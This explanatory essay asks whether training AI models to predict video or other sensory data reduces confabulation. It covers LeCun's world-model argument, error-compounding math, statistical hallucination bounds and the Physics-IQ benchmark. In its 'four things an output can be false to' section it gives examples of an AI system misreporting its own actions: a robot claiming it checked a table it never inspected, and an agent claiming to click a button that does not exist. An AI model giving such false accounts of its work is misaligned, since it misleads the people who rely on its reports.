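# Does predicting sensory futures make AI models less prone to confabulation?

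## What are sensory prediction and confabulation?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes generate fluent, specific text that is made up, such as an invented dissertation title or a precise but wrong birthday. Researchers call this hallucination or confabulation. Sensory prediction trains a model on data other than text by having it predict missing or future sensory data, usually video frames, or a compressed description of them. Many researchers and companies expect a model trained this way to confabulate less, because it learns from recordings of the world and not only from what people have written about it. The best-known advocate of this approach is Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found the company AMI. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026) summarizes LeCun's view that models relying on language alone are inherently limited in how they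 represent the world.

### From the next word to the next frame

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train one, engineers take an enormous body of text, give the model everything up to some point, and have it output a probability for every token that could come next. They compare those probabilities with the token that really came next, then nudge the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the real token would have scored a little higher. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

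$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

To generate text, the program draws a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A second stage of training, on sample instructions and human ratings, turns the model into an assistant.

The formula contains no term for truth, so a true sentence scores well only to the extent that the training text makes it likely. Scoring by likelihood works for spelling and grammar, which follow patterns that recur everywhere. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that it works badly for birthdays, because the form of a date is easy to learn but an obscure person's birth date follows from no pattern.

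A video generator learns from clips. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, lay out the most common recipe, which goes by the name of diffusion. First a separate network compresses each clip into a smaller block of numbers, $z_0$. Then the training program mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, a little or a lot depending on the step $k$:

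$$z_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_k$ falls towards zero as $k$ rises, so almost nothing of the clip remains at the last step. The generator receives the noisy block and a condition $c$, such as a caption, and estimates the noise. Training minimizes the squared difference between this estimate and the noise that was added. After training, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to remove it gradually, and decodes the result into frames. This kind of "prediction" is a filling-in, and the model predicts a future only if the condition includes the clip's opening frames. Other generators turn video into discrete tokens and predict them one after another, as a language model does with words.

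A world model is supposed to predict how a scene would change under different actions, such as a hand moving left. A finished clip from a video generator such as OpenAI's Sora is fixed, so it can't show what a different action would have done. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a transition function, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state of the scene and an action. Training one requires recordings that include the actions, which most internet video lacks. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) divides the process into three operations. An encoder compresses the current frame, a dynamics network predicts the next compressed frame from the current one and the action, and a decoder turns the prediction back into a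 picture. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point produces a long predicted future, called a rollout.

Hansen and Wang also give a simple way to check whether the system uses the actions, which is to shuffle them and measure how much worse the predictions get. If the predictions hardly get worse, the system is in effect a video generator that ignores the actions.

Latent prediction does without pixels. It is the idea behind LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and its video version V-JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained theirs on more than a million hours of internet video. They cut each clip $y$ into small blocks and delete some of them, which leaves a clip with holes, $x$. An encoder $E$ turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers. A predictor $P$ then has to produce the lists for the missing blocks, with a marker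 $\Delta$ showing where the holes are. The target comes from a second, slowly updated copy of the encoder, $\bar E$, which gets the whole clip:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar E(y) \rVert_1$$

The slow copy is there to stop the encoder from turning every clip into the same numbers. If the same encoder produced both the guesses and the targets without any constraint, it could get a perfect score that way.

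This approach leaves out whatever the model cannot predict. It keeps the path of a thrown ball, which is predictable and useful, but drops the exact position of each blade of grass, which a pixel-predicting model is penalised for missing. Every system built on the encoder also loses whatever the encoder drops, and no one specifies in advance which details will matter later. The encoder may therefore discard details that those systems need, such as the small print on a label.

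The term "latent" can be confusing here, because most video generators also work on compressed "latent" blocks. They decode those blocks back into frames, so Wu and colleagues still count them as predicting observations. A JEPA doesn't need to turn its predictions into images. Like pixel models, it can also take actions into account. Assran and colleagues froze their encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings to forecast the next compressed frame from the arm's position and movement.

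### Attaching cameras and robot arms to a language model

A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about pictures or video in text. Engineers usually build one from an existing language model. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a connector, which can be as simple as one linear transformation, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for tokens. The language model processes these visual tokens alongside the question and generates an answer one token at a time. The visual tokens share a fixed input length with the question and the answer, but Wu and colleagues warn that compressing them heavily to save space can lose small objects and brief events.

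A VLM therefore still produces its words by next-token prediction, whatever its encoder learned from. For example, Assran and colleagues fed the output of their V-JEPA 2 encoder, which had learned by sensory prediction without captions, into a language model that generated the answers. The combination scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, which was the best result at the time for a model of its size.

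A vision-language-action model (VLA) adds an action head, a network that outputs movements. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) analyses a design in which an encoder condenses the camera images, the instruction and the recent history into a context. The action head turns this context and random noise into a sequence of robot movements. Different noise can produce different movements, such as going left or right around a kitchen island.

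VLAs commonly learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task many times, and the model learns to reproduce their movements from the images. This training doesn't require the model to predict what the camera will show next, but some newer policies add that objective. In *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), a robot policy jointly learns to output movements and to predict compressed descriptions of the coming frames. A model can therefore have a camera without having been trained on sensory prediction, as many VLMs and VLAs do.

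### What counts as confabulation

The term "confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes how some patients with brain damage fill gaps in their memory with false accounts they sincerely believe. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) repeats an older phrase for this condition, "honest lying". According to *Confabulation* (2024), one reason to prefer the term to "hallucination" is that it does not suggest a language model has sensory experiences.

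A confabulation is a specific, fluent output that an AI model presents as fact or observation without an adequate basis. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it output 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. By this definition, a correct guess would also have been a confabulation, because the model would still have had no adequate basis for it. Benchmarks count false answers and can rarely detect lucky guesses, so their rates are only a proxy for how often a model confabulates.

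"I don't know" is not a confabulation. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) checked 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. In a survey of 24 of the first authors, 23 agreed that papers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for a mistake where the model gives a confident wrong answer however they rephrase the question, vary the instructions or change the sampling settings. If any version brings out the right answer, they conclude that the model had the knowledge and call the mistake a "semantic illusion". The broader definition of confabulation covers both kinds of mistake whenever the model presents as fact something it has no good grounds for.

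An ordinary error is based on something, but the source is bad or misread. A model that repeats a misprint from an encyclopedia is wrong without having made anything up, and so is one that reads a smudged 3 as an 8. Bad decisions are a separate category. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, distinguish a false picture of the world from a poor plan based on a correct picture. Robotics papers use "hallucination" more loosely. Soh and Lim call any physically invalid movement an action hallucination, such as a path that takes the arm through a solid obstacle. Such a movement is not a claim, so it is a confabulation only by analogy. The analogy is closest when a robot grasps at an object that is not there, since the movement makes sense only if the object exists.

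To lie, a speaker must say something they believe is false and intend to deceive. Confabulation requires neither that belief nor that intent. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) proposes a third category, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "bullshit", meaning speech that is indifferent to truth. This fits the bare next-token objective fairly well. It fits less well if the model internally represents the right answer but outputs something else, and experiments are needed to find out whether that happens.

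A video generator is not confabulating when a user asks for a film of a dragon and gets one, because nobody presented the dragon as an observation. The same generator's output becomes a report if it is used as one, for example when a robot relies on predicted frames to decide whether a grasp will work.

Fiction also shows that whether an answer is false depends on what it is checked against. Liu and colleagues imagine a model given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general knowledge would mark it as correct. Liu and colleagues propose specifying, for every test, the reference world (what counts as true), which part of that world the model has access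 to, and which source takes priority when two conflict.

### Four things an output can be false to

Suppose one person tells a robot to pick up a bottle of mineral water from a table, and another takes the bottle away before the arm moves. Robotics researchers have tested this situation. The camera now shows an empty table. The robot's software outputs four things: a statement that the bottle is in front of the robot, a predicted video in which the gripper closes and the bottle rises, the sentence "This brand was founded in 1921", and the sentence "I checked the table before reaching."

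The claim that the bottle is there is false to the **present input**. Anyone can settle it by looking at the current camera frame.

The predicted lift violates the **dynamics of the environment**, the rules by which one state leads to the next, because a gripper moving over an empty table cannot lift a bottle. The video can be smooth from frame to frame and still show something impossible. But if the encoder had already put a bottle into its compressed version of the scene, the predicted lift could follow correctly from a wrong starting point. Hansen and Wang observed a similar error with mazes. Their model redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data, then predicted movement through the wrong maze.

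If the brand was founded in some other year, the stated founding year contradicts **facts about the wider world**. Footage of the bottle doesn't show when the brand was founded unless the label prints the date, so a model could predict every splash and wobble correctly and still have no basis for giving the year.

The report about checking misrepresents **the model's own state**, which here includes what the system has done. The evidence is in the robot's logs. If the robot made no inspection, the sentence is false even if the bottle was there all along. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case in software, where an agent claims to have clicked a button that isn't on the web page.

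Success on one of these need not carry over to another. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in small artificial worlds where a program records everything that is true. In the grid worlds, which the models received as text, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall error rate. It was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was directly in view and on 25.3% of questions that required working out what an action would cause. The much weaker GPT-5.4-mini was wrong on 19.8% of the questions about what was in view, but it did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the causal questions, with an error rate of 22.2%.

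These were text descriptions, not camera images, so the exact rates are weak evidence about robots. They do show that truthfulness isn't one quantity that rises or falls as a whole. A video model that gets falling objects right has passed a test of dynamics, but whether it would also help a chatbot get birthdays right needs separate evidence. The later sections each cover one or two of the four.

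## Why might sensory prediction reduce confabulation, and does the argument hold?

LeCun and the people who work with him have made the case for sensory prediction in pieces, across papers, lectures and company announcements. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Text leaves out most of what there is to know about the world, so language models have, as LeCun put it in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), "limited knowledge of the underlying reality".
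2. Cameras and other sensors record what text leaves out, in enormous quantities.
3. A model can predict sensory data well only if it learns how the world works, for example that space has three dimensions and that objects move independently of one another.
4. A model that has learned how the world works can tell the possible from the impossible. LeCun (2022), in the position paper behind JEPA, describes common sense as a collection of models that tell an agent "what is likely, what is plausible, and what is impossible".
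5. A system with such a model can try out an action in its predictions first, and drop it if the predicted outcome is bad or impossible.

A system built this way should therefore make things up less often.

For premise 2, LeCun compares a language model's training data with what a small child sees. In the slides for his *World Models* lecture (2026), he estimates that a large model's training text contains about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He puts a four-year-old's visual input at 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, based on 16,000 waking hours and two million optic nerve fibres that each carry about one byte per second. These totals are nearly equal, but two years earlier his estimate for the child was about fifty times larger than for the model, because he assumed ten bytes per second per fibre and a smaller training set. Neither comparison accounts for what the bytes are about. A four-year-old's visual input provides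 no way of knowing a fact such as Adam Kalai's birthday.

Premise 3 was a hypothesis that guided research. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun recalls working on video prediction for at least ten years in the hope that a system would learn the structure of the world that way. This turned out to be much harder than learning from text. Physics benchmarks can test how much of that structure video-prediction systems have learned.

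Premise 5, which is about actions, is less convincing when the action is writing a sentence. If a robot pushes a glass towards the edge of a table, a good world model predicts that the glass will fall. If a chatbot prints "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July", the physical consequence is some text on a screen, which a world model could predict perfectly whether or not the date is right.

### Tying words to things

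Premise 1 draws on two older arguments about meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never reaches the things the words refer to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed connecting a basic set of words to the senses, through the ability to recognise what they refer to. A learner can then use those words to learn others. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise a zebra the first time they see one.

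The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, then cuts in and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it has nothing to base useful advice on. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They left open the possibility that it could if the training data also included something that ties the words to the world.

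If they are right, a text-only model lacks something that a model trained on video could have. But both arguments are about meaning, and a meaningful sentence can still be made up. The term "confabulation" comes from work with brain-damaged patients, whose words were as grounded as anyone's because they had spent their lives seeing and handling the things they talked about. Kalai and colleagues also describe a trivial program that never hallucinates, even though it has no senses. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Grounding of Harnad's kind is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding confabulation.

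Sensory prediction could still make some confabulations rarer. A system that connects the word "bottle" to how bottles look can check whether "there is a bottle on the table" matches the camera image.

### Fewer absurdities or fewer falsehoods?

The five premises can support two conclusions. The modest claim is that sensory prediction leads to fewer physical absurdities, such as a plan that moves a robot arm through a wall. The strong claim is that it leads to fewer false statements in general, including wrong birthdays and invented court cases.

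LeCun mostly makes the modest claim for his alternative. In the 2022 paper, he says the benefit is common sense. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he complained that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions and said this might be dangerous, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him calling prediction of consequences the only way to build a reliable agent. AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe" for uses such as industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. Its statement of purpose doesn't mention hallucination or factual accuracy.

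He goes further in criticizing language models in his 2024 slides, where he states that they "cannot be made factual" and lists hallucinations among their weaknesses. A listener could easily infer that his proposed replacement would be factual, though he promises common sense, planning and safety rather than factuality. By the 2026 lecture, his slides no longer mentioned hallucination.

AMI's business partner Nabla, which makes AI assistants for doctors, comes closer to the strong claim. Nabla (2025) called hallucinations a structural constraint of language models and presented world models as the next major shift, with "deterministic, auditable decision-making". Its follow-up announcement, *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (Groll, Raison and Lebrun, 2026), repeated the promise of deterministic decisions but did not mention hallucinations. Determinism wouldn't rule out confabulation,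 because a deterministic system can give the same wrong answer every time.

Anima Anandkumar, a professor of computing at Caltech, makes the strong claim most directly, though about a different kind of training. Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* quotes her as saying that one of the biggest problems with language models is that "they lack physical grounding". They can produce plenty of theory about tennis, for instance, but can't play it. Her group builds models called neural operators, which learn from detailed physical data on things like soil and clouds. She expects their output to be "physically valid and factually correct". Those are close to the same thing for a cloud simulation, but a biography can be physically valid and still give the wrong birthday, since a person can be born on any day of the year.

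Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* also makes the strong claim, describing robust world models as a "scientifically plausible tool for extinguishing AI hallucinations". That conclusion doesn't follow from the five premises without a sixth, that a model of what is physically possible can rule out most false statements. It can rule out some. Communications of the ACM mentions chatbot advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, and a system that could predict what glue and rocks do to people might have caught those errors, but it would not catch an invented dissertation title, because nothing about the title is physically impossible.

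### Do small errors doom long outputs?

LeCun has a second argument against language models, which doesn't depend on what they learn from. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the output outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If a model makes an average of one error per thousand tokens ($e = 0.001$), a 1,000-token answer (roughly 750 words) has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. LeCun wrote in his 2024 slides that this decline can't be fixed "without a major redesign".

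The algebra is correct, but real models violate all of the argument's assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists them: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that a transformer, the kind of network in nearly all chatbots, processes everything it has already written before it adds the next token. An error at one position can therefore raise or lower the chance of error at later ones.

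Repair makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a 1% chance at each later token of getting back on track, by noticing a contradiction for example. (The 1% is only an illustration.) The chance of being on track after many steps then settles at

$$\frac{r}{r+e} = \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.001} \approx 91\%$$

and stays there however long the output gets. Miranda proposes fitting a model of this kind to the success rates of real systems, especially those that work with a checker such as a proof-verification program. If it fits better, the exponential formula is the wrong description of those systems.

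Longer outputs can be more accurate than short ones. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter over hundreds of tokens and got the right answer, 1. Under LeCun's formula, the extra tokens should have made a correct answer less likely. LeCun acknowledges on the opening slide of his 2026 lecture that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. To have even a 50% chance of completing 10,000 tokens of reasoning correctly without repairing any mistakes, a model would need an error rate below 1 in 14,000 tokens.

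However, errors that depend on each other can also make matters worse. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) treats text generation as imitating an expert. Once the model strays from the expert's path, it faces situations its training never covered, and total error grows somewhere between linearly and quadratically with length. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a simple version in which each past error slightly raises the chance of the next, but doesn't fit it to data. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on simple tasks that repeat the same operation dropped sharply at lengths of roughly 10 to 300, far too short to fill the models' context windows.

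Correcting errors along the way also helps less with confabulation than with reasoning. A model that corrects a slip halfway through a calculation can still reach the right answer, but an invented birthday in a biography stays false however many correct sentences follow it. When every sentence has to be true, the chance of an error-free text does fall with length, though this applies to encyclopedias as well as to model output.

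The formula doesn't favour sensory prediction, because it has no term for what the tokens represent. LeCun notes in his 2024 slides that they may stand for words, image patches or bits of speech. A model that generates video frame by frame, at 24 frames per second, takes 1,440 steps to produce one minute. With the same error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a flawless minute is 24%, lower than for the 1,000-token answer. Predicting representations instead of pixels doesn't avoid the problem. In LeCun's own design for planning, the world model "is applied auto-regressively in representation space". That makes it a rollout, so the argument applies to it as much as to a chatbot.

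Defenders of world models have two good answers. The first is to predict in fewer, larger steps. LeCun wants a hierarchy in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, so a trip from New York to Paris breaks down into "get to the airport" and "catch the plane" instead of millions of muscle movements. The second is to replan often from new observations. A robot can plan a minute ahead, act for one second, then look through its camera again and make a new plan. It then relies on only 24 predicted frames at a time, and the chance that all of them are right is about 98%. But the correction comes from the new camera images, so the robot would get the same benefit if its world model had learned from text. A chatbot that looks things up gets a similar benefit.

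### A ball behind a screen

Working out what training on video rewards helps show whether it discourages confabulation. In a hypothetical large set of films, a ball rolls behind a screen. It comes out on the left in 70% of them and on the right in 30%, and nothing visible beforehand indicates which side. Each exit is one metre from the middle of the screen. A model receives each film up to the moment the ball disappears and has to generate the rest.

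| Predictor | What it shows | Wrong about the exit | Average squared error (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated sampler | Left in 70% of its films, right in 30% | 42% | 1.68 |
| Always left | Left | 30% | 1.20 |
| Squared-error predictor | A ball 40 cm left of the middle | Always | 0.84 |

The calibrated sampler has learned the true frequencies and draws from them at random. It is wrong whenever the side it shows differs from the side the ball takes, so its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. A model that always shows left is wrong only 30% of the time. The squared-error predictor outputs the mean position, because that minimises the average squared distance from the real one: 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4 metres. No ball in any of the films comes out there, so this predictor gets the best score despite being the worst of the three at showing where the ball went. With real images the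 same effect produces a faint smear, which is why LeCun describes pixel-level prediction as blurry in his slides.

Likelihood, the scoring rule behind language models, rewards a different prediction. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real outcome. It averages 0.61 for a model that assigns 70% to left and 30% to right, and 1.39 for one that assigns 99% to left. Training therefore pushes the model towards the true probabilities. But sampling films from those probabilities gives the wrong exit more often than always showing left.

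Modern video generators mostly behave like the sampler, even though diffusion training also minimises a squared difference. When the program starts from pure noise, the network's best estimate of the clean film is a blend of both exits, but the program takes only a small step towards that blend. Chance differences in the noise shift the partly cleaned picture towards one exit, the network's next estimate shifts the same way, and the final film shows one sharp ball at one exit. A perfectly trained generator would put the ball at the left exit 70% of the time.

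None of the three predictors can abstain, because every video frame has to show something and no frame can express "I don't know which side". Video is more limited in this respect than text, which does contain sentences such as "nobody knows where the ball went", even if they are rare. A viewer who sees one sharp clip can't tell whether the model gave that outcome a probability of 70% or 99.9%.

Generating many films can still reveal the uncertainty, though. If about thirty out of a hundred show an exit to the right, the spread shows that the exit is unpredictable. Researchers at Oxford have built a confabulation detector for language models on the same principle. According to Communications of the ACM, they ask the same question several times and check whether the answers differ in meaning. Among 150 factual claims in generated biographies, this method found 45 errors. One of its inventors,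 Sebastian Farquhar, warns that it doesn't work when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. The test would therefore miss the errors of the always-left predictor, which never varies its answer and is wrong in three films out of ten.

More video helps a model predict where each ball will exit only if the opening frames contain a clue. Suppose balls with a slight backspin go right and the rest go left. A model could then predict every exit correctly by learning to spot the spin, and video would be the natural place to learn it. If the opening frames contain no such clue, more films will only make the 70% estimate more precise.

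### Facts that appear only once

The difference between patterned and patternless facts also matters in the mathematical theory of hallucination in language models. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a well-trained model has to make up some kinds of facts even if its training data contain no errors. Their example is a sentence like "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". No rule determines whether it is true, and most sentences of that form would be false.

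Suppose a model trains on 1,000 posts about lunches, and 500 of the lunches appear exactly once. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing says how much of the world is still missing from a sample: the share of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be entirely new. Here about half of all future lunch posts will describe lunches that aren't in the training data. A calibrated model has to match that, so about half of the lunches it generates will be ones it has never seen. It can't know which unseen lunches took place, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all the new lunches it reports will therefore be invented. For at least 99% of training sets,

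$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts seen once and $n$ is the number of training documents. The two fractions are tiny for lunches, because there are so many possible false lunches and so many documents. For birthdays this version is useless, as it happens. There are only 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the first fraction alone is 300/364, or 82%.

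The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, fixed this. It also added questions and the option to answer "I don't know", which the earlier proof lacked. The new bound is

$$\text{error rate} \ge sr - \frac{2}{|\text{wrong answers}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here $sr$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If there are a billion examples and 20% are birthdays that appear once, perhaps in an obituary, then a perfectly calibrated model with 364 wrong answers per question must give a wrong date at least 18.9% of the time. Einstein's birthday isn't a problem because it appears many times.

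The proof links generating statements to sorting them into valid ones and errors. The statements to be sorted are half real training examples and half random errors, and each counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which this sorting goes wrong. The sorting is easy for spelling but close to chance for birthdays the model never saw, so nearly everything it generates about those birthdays will be wrong.

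The key assumption is calibration, which training tends to produce. If a model's high probabilities were all a bit too high, scaling them down would lower the training penalty, so training should already have done this by the time it ends. Kalai and colleagues stress that this makes hallucination inevitable only for base models, meaning models before the second stage of training. The database program that answers "I don't know" avoids errors by being badly calibrated, since it gives that answer far more often than it appears in the training data. Whether the second stage teaches a model to abstain depends largely on how developers grade its answers.

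The 2025 proof covers any model that learns a probability distribution from examples, not just next-word predictors, and the paper explicitly allows for "text or multimodal inputs". It should therefore carry over to video, with some care about what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, points out that the theory has no concept of truth beyond the training distribution, so a fact is whatever the source of documents could produce. For a video model, the counterpart would be any clip that a camera somewhere could have recorded. A generated street that exists nowhere would not be an error as long as it looked like a street, unless the prompt asked for a particular one.

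Particular streets are full of facts that follow no pattern, such as what is written on the third shop sign or which way the door of number 12 opens. Most such details appear in one clip or none, but a model that has to draw the street must still put something on the sign. It invents these details for the same reason that a language model invents birthdays. The exact bounds don't transfer automatically, because they assume a finite list of possible answers and a calibrated model, and diffusion training only approximates the likelihood score that leads to calibration.

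Physics is different because it has patterns, such as objects falling down, which appear in millions of clips. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that follow from rules or appear many times, or to make errors that a system could detect by comparing its output with a source it has been given. This covers false claims about the camera image and impossible predictions of how the bottle on the table will move. It doesn't cover the year the bottle's brand was founded, if that year rarely appears in the training data, so there is still a statistical reason for a model to hallucinate it.

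This leaves room for the modest claim. Kalai and colleagues list "poor models" as a separate cause of errors, and give the example of an old type of language model that uses only the last two words of context. It can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "was completely out of", because the "she" or "he" is too far back, so it will be wrong at least half the time however much text it is trained on. A text-only model may have a similar limitation with questions about space and movement, and sensory training could remove it.

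Video could also help with birthdays if someone in it says the date or the date appears on a cake, because a fact that had appeared once would then appear twice. But in that case the video is serving as more text. Video also adds a huge number of new one-off facts about shop signs and doors.

### Prediction without pixels

LeCun would accept much of this as a criticism of video generators. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he argued at the RAISE Summit in July 2026 that most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable at the level of pixels, and that video generators mask this with plausible invented details. His slides from April include "generative models" and "video generation systems" in a list of what world models should not be. He wants latent prediction that takes actions into account.

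His reason is that a language model can give a probability to every possible next token, because it chooses from a finite set, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame. "You can't really represent a distribution over all possible things that may happen," he said in a debate reported by The Decoder. He concludes that the system should discard what it can't predict, as physicists do when they calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

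Evidence that video generators invent things therefore counts against the idea that a world model will emerge from enough multimodal data, which Quanta Magazine describes as the bet of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It doesn't count directly against JEPA.

The encoder might discard the side on which the ball exits. The predicted description would then amount to "a ball comes out from behind the screen". This vaguer prediction is correct in every film, which is an improvement on all three predictors in the table. But the description doesn't indicate that the side is missing. If someone connects a language model to it and asks which side the ball came out, the language model's training on text determines whether it answers "left" or "I can't tell".

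Alternatively, the encoder may keep the information about which side the ball is on. Training favours this, because the same encoder has to handle millions of clips in which a ball's position is perfectly predictable and useful. The predictor then has to give a single guess. V-JEPA 2 is trained to minimise the sum of absolute differences, and the best single guess by that measure is the median, which is left when 70% of the balls are on the left. In this example V-JEPA 2 would always predict left and be wrong 30% of the time, with no pixels to make the mistake visible. A version trained on squared differences would predict the average of the two descriptions, which might not describe any possible scene.

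LeCun's full design can avoid this by adding a variable for whatever the model can't know in advance, so that one setting gives "left" and another gives "right". According to his 2024 slides, a planner can go through the settings and prepare for the average case or the worst case. A robot that has to catch the ball could then wait at a spot from which it can reach both exits. This is the most sensible behaviour so far and the closest to expressing uncertainty, but it comes from considering several outcomes, which is also possible by generating a hundred videos. If the planner instead picks one setting at random according to the true frequencies, it is again wrong 42% of the time.

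He also recommends replacing probabilities with an "energy", a score that is low when two things are compatible and high when they aren't. A ball that comes out on either side would get a low energy, and a ball that passes through a brick wall would get a high one. This is enough to support the modest claim. But all 365 possible dates for Adam Kalai's birthday are compatible with everything cameras have recorded of how people and objects behave, so they all get the same low energy. An engineer could add a rule making the system answer "I don't know" whenever too many answers tie, but the same rule would work on the probabilities of an ordinary language model.

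## Do models that predict video learn the physics they depict?

The third premise in the case for sensory prediction was that a model can predict sensory data well only if it learns how the world works. People can check this premise by watching and measuring the videos that video generators produce. If a generator can make convincing videos of falling balls without having learned how balls fall, then a model needs to learn less physics to predict convincingly than the premise assumes.

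### Comparing generated films with real ones

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test that compares generated clips with films of real experiments. They set up 66 small scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and filmed each for eight seconds from three angles. A model receives the first three seconds, or only the final frame of that footage, usually with a description that doesn't reveal the outcome. It must then generate the remaining five seconds.

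A program does the scoring. It marks every pixel that changes noticeably over time and compares the marked regions in the two films. The simplest measure divides the area where both films show movement by the area where at least one does:

$$\text{spatial overlap} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{generated}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{generated}}|}$$

In the real film, the dominoes fall only on one side of the duck. If the dominoes in the generated video fall on both sides and cover twice the area, the overlap is one half. Two other measures take into account when the movement happens and how much there is, and a fourth compares the pixels directly. Two takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so Motamed and colleagues filmed every scene twice and set the agreement between the two real takes as a score of 100.

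Motamed and colleagues tested eight models. The best, a version of VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its clips looked the most real. When the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro pick out the generated clip from a pair, it correctly identified Sora's clips only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The paper concludes that visual realism is uncorrelated with physical understanding. Eight models are too few to establish that, and Sora lost points for often cutting to a new camera angle despite instructions not to, which has nothing to do with physics. Some individual clips are more persuasive. In one scene, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. Every frame of Runway Gen 3's continuation looks fine, but the sequence is impossible, because a candle appears out of nowhere when the flame touches the water,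 and the match lights it.

Physics-IQ became a standard test on which developers reported their scores. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues audited it in *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), with two of its creators as advisers. They judged 69 of the 198 text prompts to be unclear or wrong. One described a tennis ball hitting a rubber duck but didn't indicate the ball's speed, so a generator could reasonably let the ball stop. In 59 of the films, something unrelated to the experiment moved, and the scoring program had counted that movement as physics.

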